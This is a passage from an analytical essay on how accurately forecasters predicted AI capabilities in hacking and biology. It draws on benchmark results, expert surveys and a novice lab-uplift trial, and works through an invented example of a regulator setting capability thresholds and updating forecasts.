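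Infrequent measurement can also make progress look uneven. Nobody publicly repeated the 2016 match for years, so improvements during that time didn't show up in public match results. Where researchers measured more often, progress looked smoother. Until Mythos Preview arrived, leaving out any one model barely changed the institute's estimate of how fast the hacking time horizon was growing. Some scores haven't jumped at all, such as the zero on Irregular's Elite challenges.

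People often extrapolate too little, expecting a score's rise to slow down. The survey respondents who expected 62% on Cybench, when the result was 82%, are one example. A larger example is a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and related technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers.

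| AI outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely. Across the whole tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat the rule either.

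People don't underestimate every technology. Forecasters in the same tournament expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Forecasters also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 32 times as much as the machines actually captured. The trend rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly or rarely happen.

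Extrapolation can also underestimate growth. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling an up-to-date starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents' forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, the software benchmark, were too high.

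Forecasters may underestimate a model by judging it on its results in a poor set-up. Shapira describes an April 2026 study in which Gemini 3 Pro solved 52% of 200 old hacking puzzles with the tools of Kali Linux and 42.5% on ordinary Ubuntu Linux. Computing budgets matter too. When Meta tested its Muse Spark 1.1 model on Cybench, a typical solved task took about 20,000 tokens of output, but the hardest took between 240,000 and 360,000. A tester who stopped every attempt at 100,000 tokens would probably have recorded the hardest tasks as failures.

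Better elicitation doesn't always help much, though. In the study of 30 web puzzles, more elaborate agents were cheaper and more consistent than simpler ones, but the strong designs all stopped at the same 19 solutions. In AI vs Humans, an agent that had taken about 500 hours to build solved the same number of puzzles as one that had taken 17.

Of the three explanations, too little extrapolation has the best support, because it appears in two separate groups of forecasters and on several subjects within AI. The evidence on elicitation mostly shows that test scores can be too low, and it doesn't show how many forecasters those scores misled. None of the three justifies expecting every AI ability to arrive early, and the evidence from biology is a clear reason not to.

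### Biology: early on the test, late in the laboratory

In biology, as in hacking, people worry that AI could give dangerous skills to someone who lacks them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about this risk. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments.

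Most experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the AI abilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, one of those abilities, by April 2025, within months of the survey. A second ability, writing good long answers to questions about biological threats, had probably arrived by then too.

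The forecasters expected the test result at least five years later than it came. A trial that began two months later showed that the test implied little about how inexperienced people would perform in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3 and had no filters to block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus used in laboratories.

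Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of several tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

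AI helped most with keeping cells alive, where 69% of its users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. It helped less with assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any one language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work.

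Novices benefited much more on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked people to predict the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

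| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters expected too much of AI. Superforecasters came closest, although their forecasts of AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament had been less accurate than those of experts. A general habit of expecting little change would explain both results, since it makes forecasts more accurate on questions where little changes and less accurate on those where a lot does. If so, a forecaster's record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the other.

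After seeing the trial's result, the forecasters may have given it too much weight. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, their median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7%, and half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, one extra success would change the rate by about as much as the gap between those two figures. Chance alone could easily put the result of a repeat outside that range, and the models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

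The comparison with hacking is also imperfect. The trial tested whether AI could help a beginner with physical lab work, while hacking contests mostly test what an agent can do by itself on a computer. Breaking into a network doesn't require lab work, so the gap between passing a test and doing harm should be smaller in hacking. Some gap remains because real networks have defenders and attackers need a way to profit.

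### Turning a vague forecast into a useful one

Suppose a regulator plans to require stronger safeguards once AI can break into a defended company's network. On 1 January 2027 it asks a forecaster when this will happen, and the forecaster answers "probably around 2028". This example and its numbers are invented, but the answer has the same problems that spoiled earlier forecasts.

The forecaster and the regulator agree in advance on a test to resolve the question. An agent must take control of a new simulated network while two professionals respond to alerts. It gets ten runs, each with $5,000 of computing. Staff may restart a crashed agent but not advise it. A named laboratory tests each model, with its safeguards off, in three different agent programs and counts the best result, so one bad set-up is less likely to hide the ability. If nobody runs the test, the question is void, so the forecaster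 doesn't have to guess what companies will publish.

Forecasting several thresholds is more informative than forecasting one, because a single pass mark doesn't distinguish a model that narrowly fails from one that is nowhere near passing. The regulator's threshold is five successes in ten runs. The forecaster adds an easier threshold of one success and a harder one of five successes in which the defenders don't notice the attack until it is over.

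**Widen the early tail.** The forecaster first assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, and gives the regulator's threshold a 5% chance by June 2027, 20% by December 2027 and 60% by December 2028. Then the forecaster considers a jump like the ones in 2026, which would raise those chances to 50%, 80% and 95%. With a 25% chance of a jump, the forecast for June is

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 50% = 16%

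The same method gives 35% for December 2027 and 69% for December 2028. Allowing for a jump more than triples the earliest figure but raises the last one by only nine percentage points, so one can take early arrival seriously without expecting it.

After doing the same for the other thresholds, the forecaster has this table.

| Successes in ten runs | By June 2027 | By December 2027 | By December 2028 |
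|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one | 31% | 54% | 85% |
| At least five (regulator's threshold) | 16% | 35% | 69% |
| At least five, unnoticed | 6% | 15% | 38% |

The early figure can change what the regulator should do. If preparing the safeguards now would cost $10 million and being unprepared in June would cost $100 million, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of needing them by then is above 10%. The regulator should therefore start preparing at 16%, but it would have waited if a forecaster had ignored jumps and said 5%.

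**Refresh the forecast at each model release.** In March 2027 a new model succeeds in one of its ten runs. The forecaster had thought this 60% likely by March if a jump was under way and 10% likely if not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a jump rises from 25% to

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 67%

The forecast for the regulator's threshold by December 2027 then rises from 35% to 60%. If the model had failed every run, the same calculation would have lowered it to 28%. The increase should probably be a little larger, because a model that already wins once in ten runs is closer to winning five than the original estimates assumed.

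A release in this sense includes a new version under an old name, such as the stronger version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute says that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model.

**Forecast harm separately.** The regulator also wants to know the chance that an attack run mainly by AI will cost one company at least $100 million during 2028. The forecaster starts with the 35% chance that a model reaches the threshold by the end of 2027. If one does, the forecaster gives a 50% chance that criminals get hold of a model that good in time, and a 20% chance that they then cause that much damage. If no model reaches the threshold, criminals using weaker AI still have a 1% chance of doing so. The total is

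0.35 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.01 = 4%

So a 35% chance of a dangerous ability corresponds to a 4% chance of this particular harm. By splitting the forecast, we can also estimate what safeguards might achieve. If they halved the chance that criminals get access, the risk would fall to about 2.4%.

The biosecurity forecasters did something similar. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. These figures are opinions about events that have not happened, so their accuracy is unknown, but they are far more useful to a regulator than a forecast of when AI will pass a virology test.

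A good record of predicting test scores doesn't make someone's estimates of harm trustworthy. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term catastrophic risks, so it was no guide to which of those beliefs to trust.

### Is hacking a special case?

Someone could object that hacking is a poor guide to other dangers because it gives fast, clear feedback. A flag is either right or wrong, and a computer can check it instantly, so a developer can let a model practise millions of times and reward each success. An agent can also try an exploit, see it fail and try another within seconds. In a biology laboratory, cells may take days to die, and the cause may be unclear. Persuading people or running a long criminal operation also gives slow and ambiguous feedback.

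Results within hacking support this objection. Shapira describes BountyBench, a benchmark built from 40 real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. The best agents patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 67.5% when they knew what they were looking for, but found only 12.5% without that information. Automatic feedback helps an agent much less when it has to search without knowing whether a flaw exists. These results predate the Astra models' success on Zero Energy, so the gap may have narrowed.

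The laboratory trial suggests that the objection is right about physical work, but it is a weaker reason to ignore early surprises elsewhere. The virology test had no flags and no server to attack, and AI still reached the level of the best team at least five years before most forecasters expected. However, it was also a written test, and a machine can mark many written tests quickly.

The objection should therefore change the numbers more than the method. In a field where feedback is slow, a forecaster could reasonably assign a jump a 10% chance instead of 25%. With the other figures unchanged, the regulator's threshold would then have a 9.5% chance of being met by June, just below the 10% at which preparing early is worthwhile. The regulator's decision would depend on how far the speed of progress in hacking carries over to the other field. In biology, the evidence on this so far differs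 between written tests and laboratory work.
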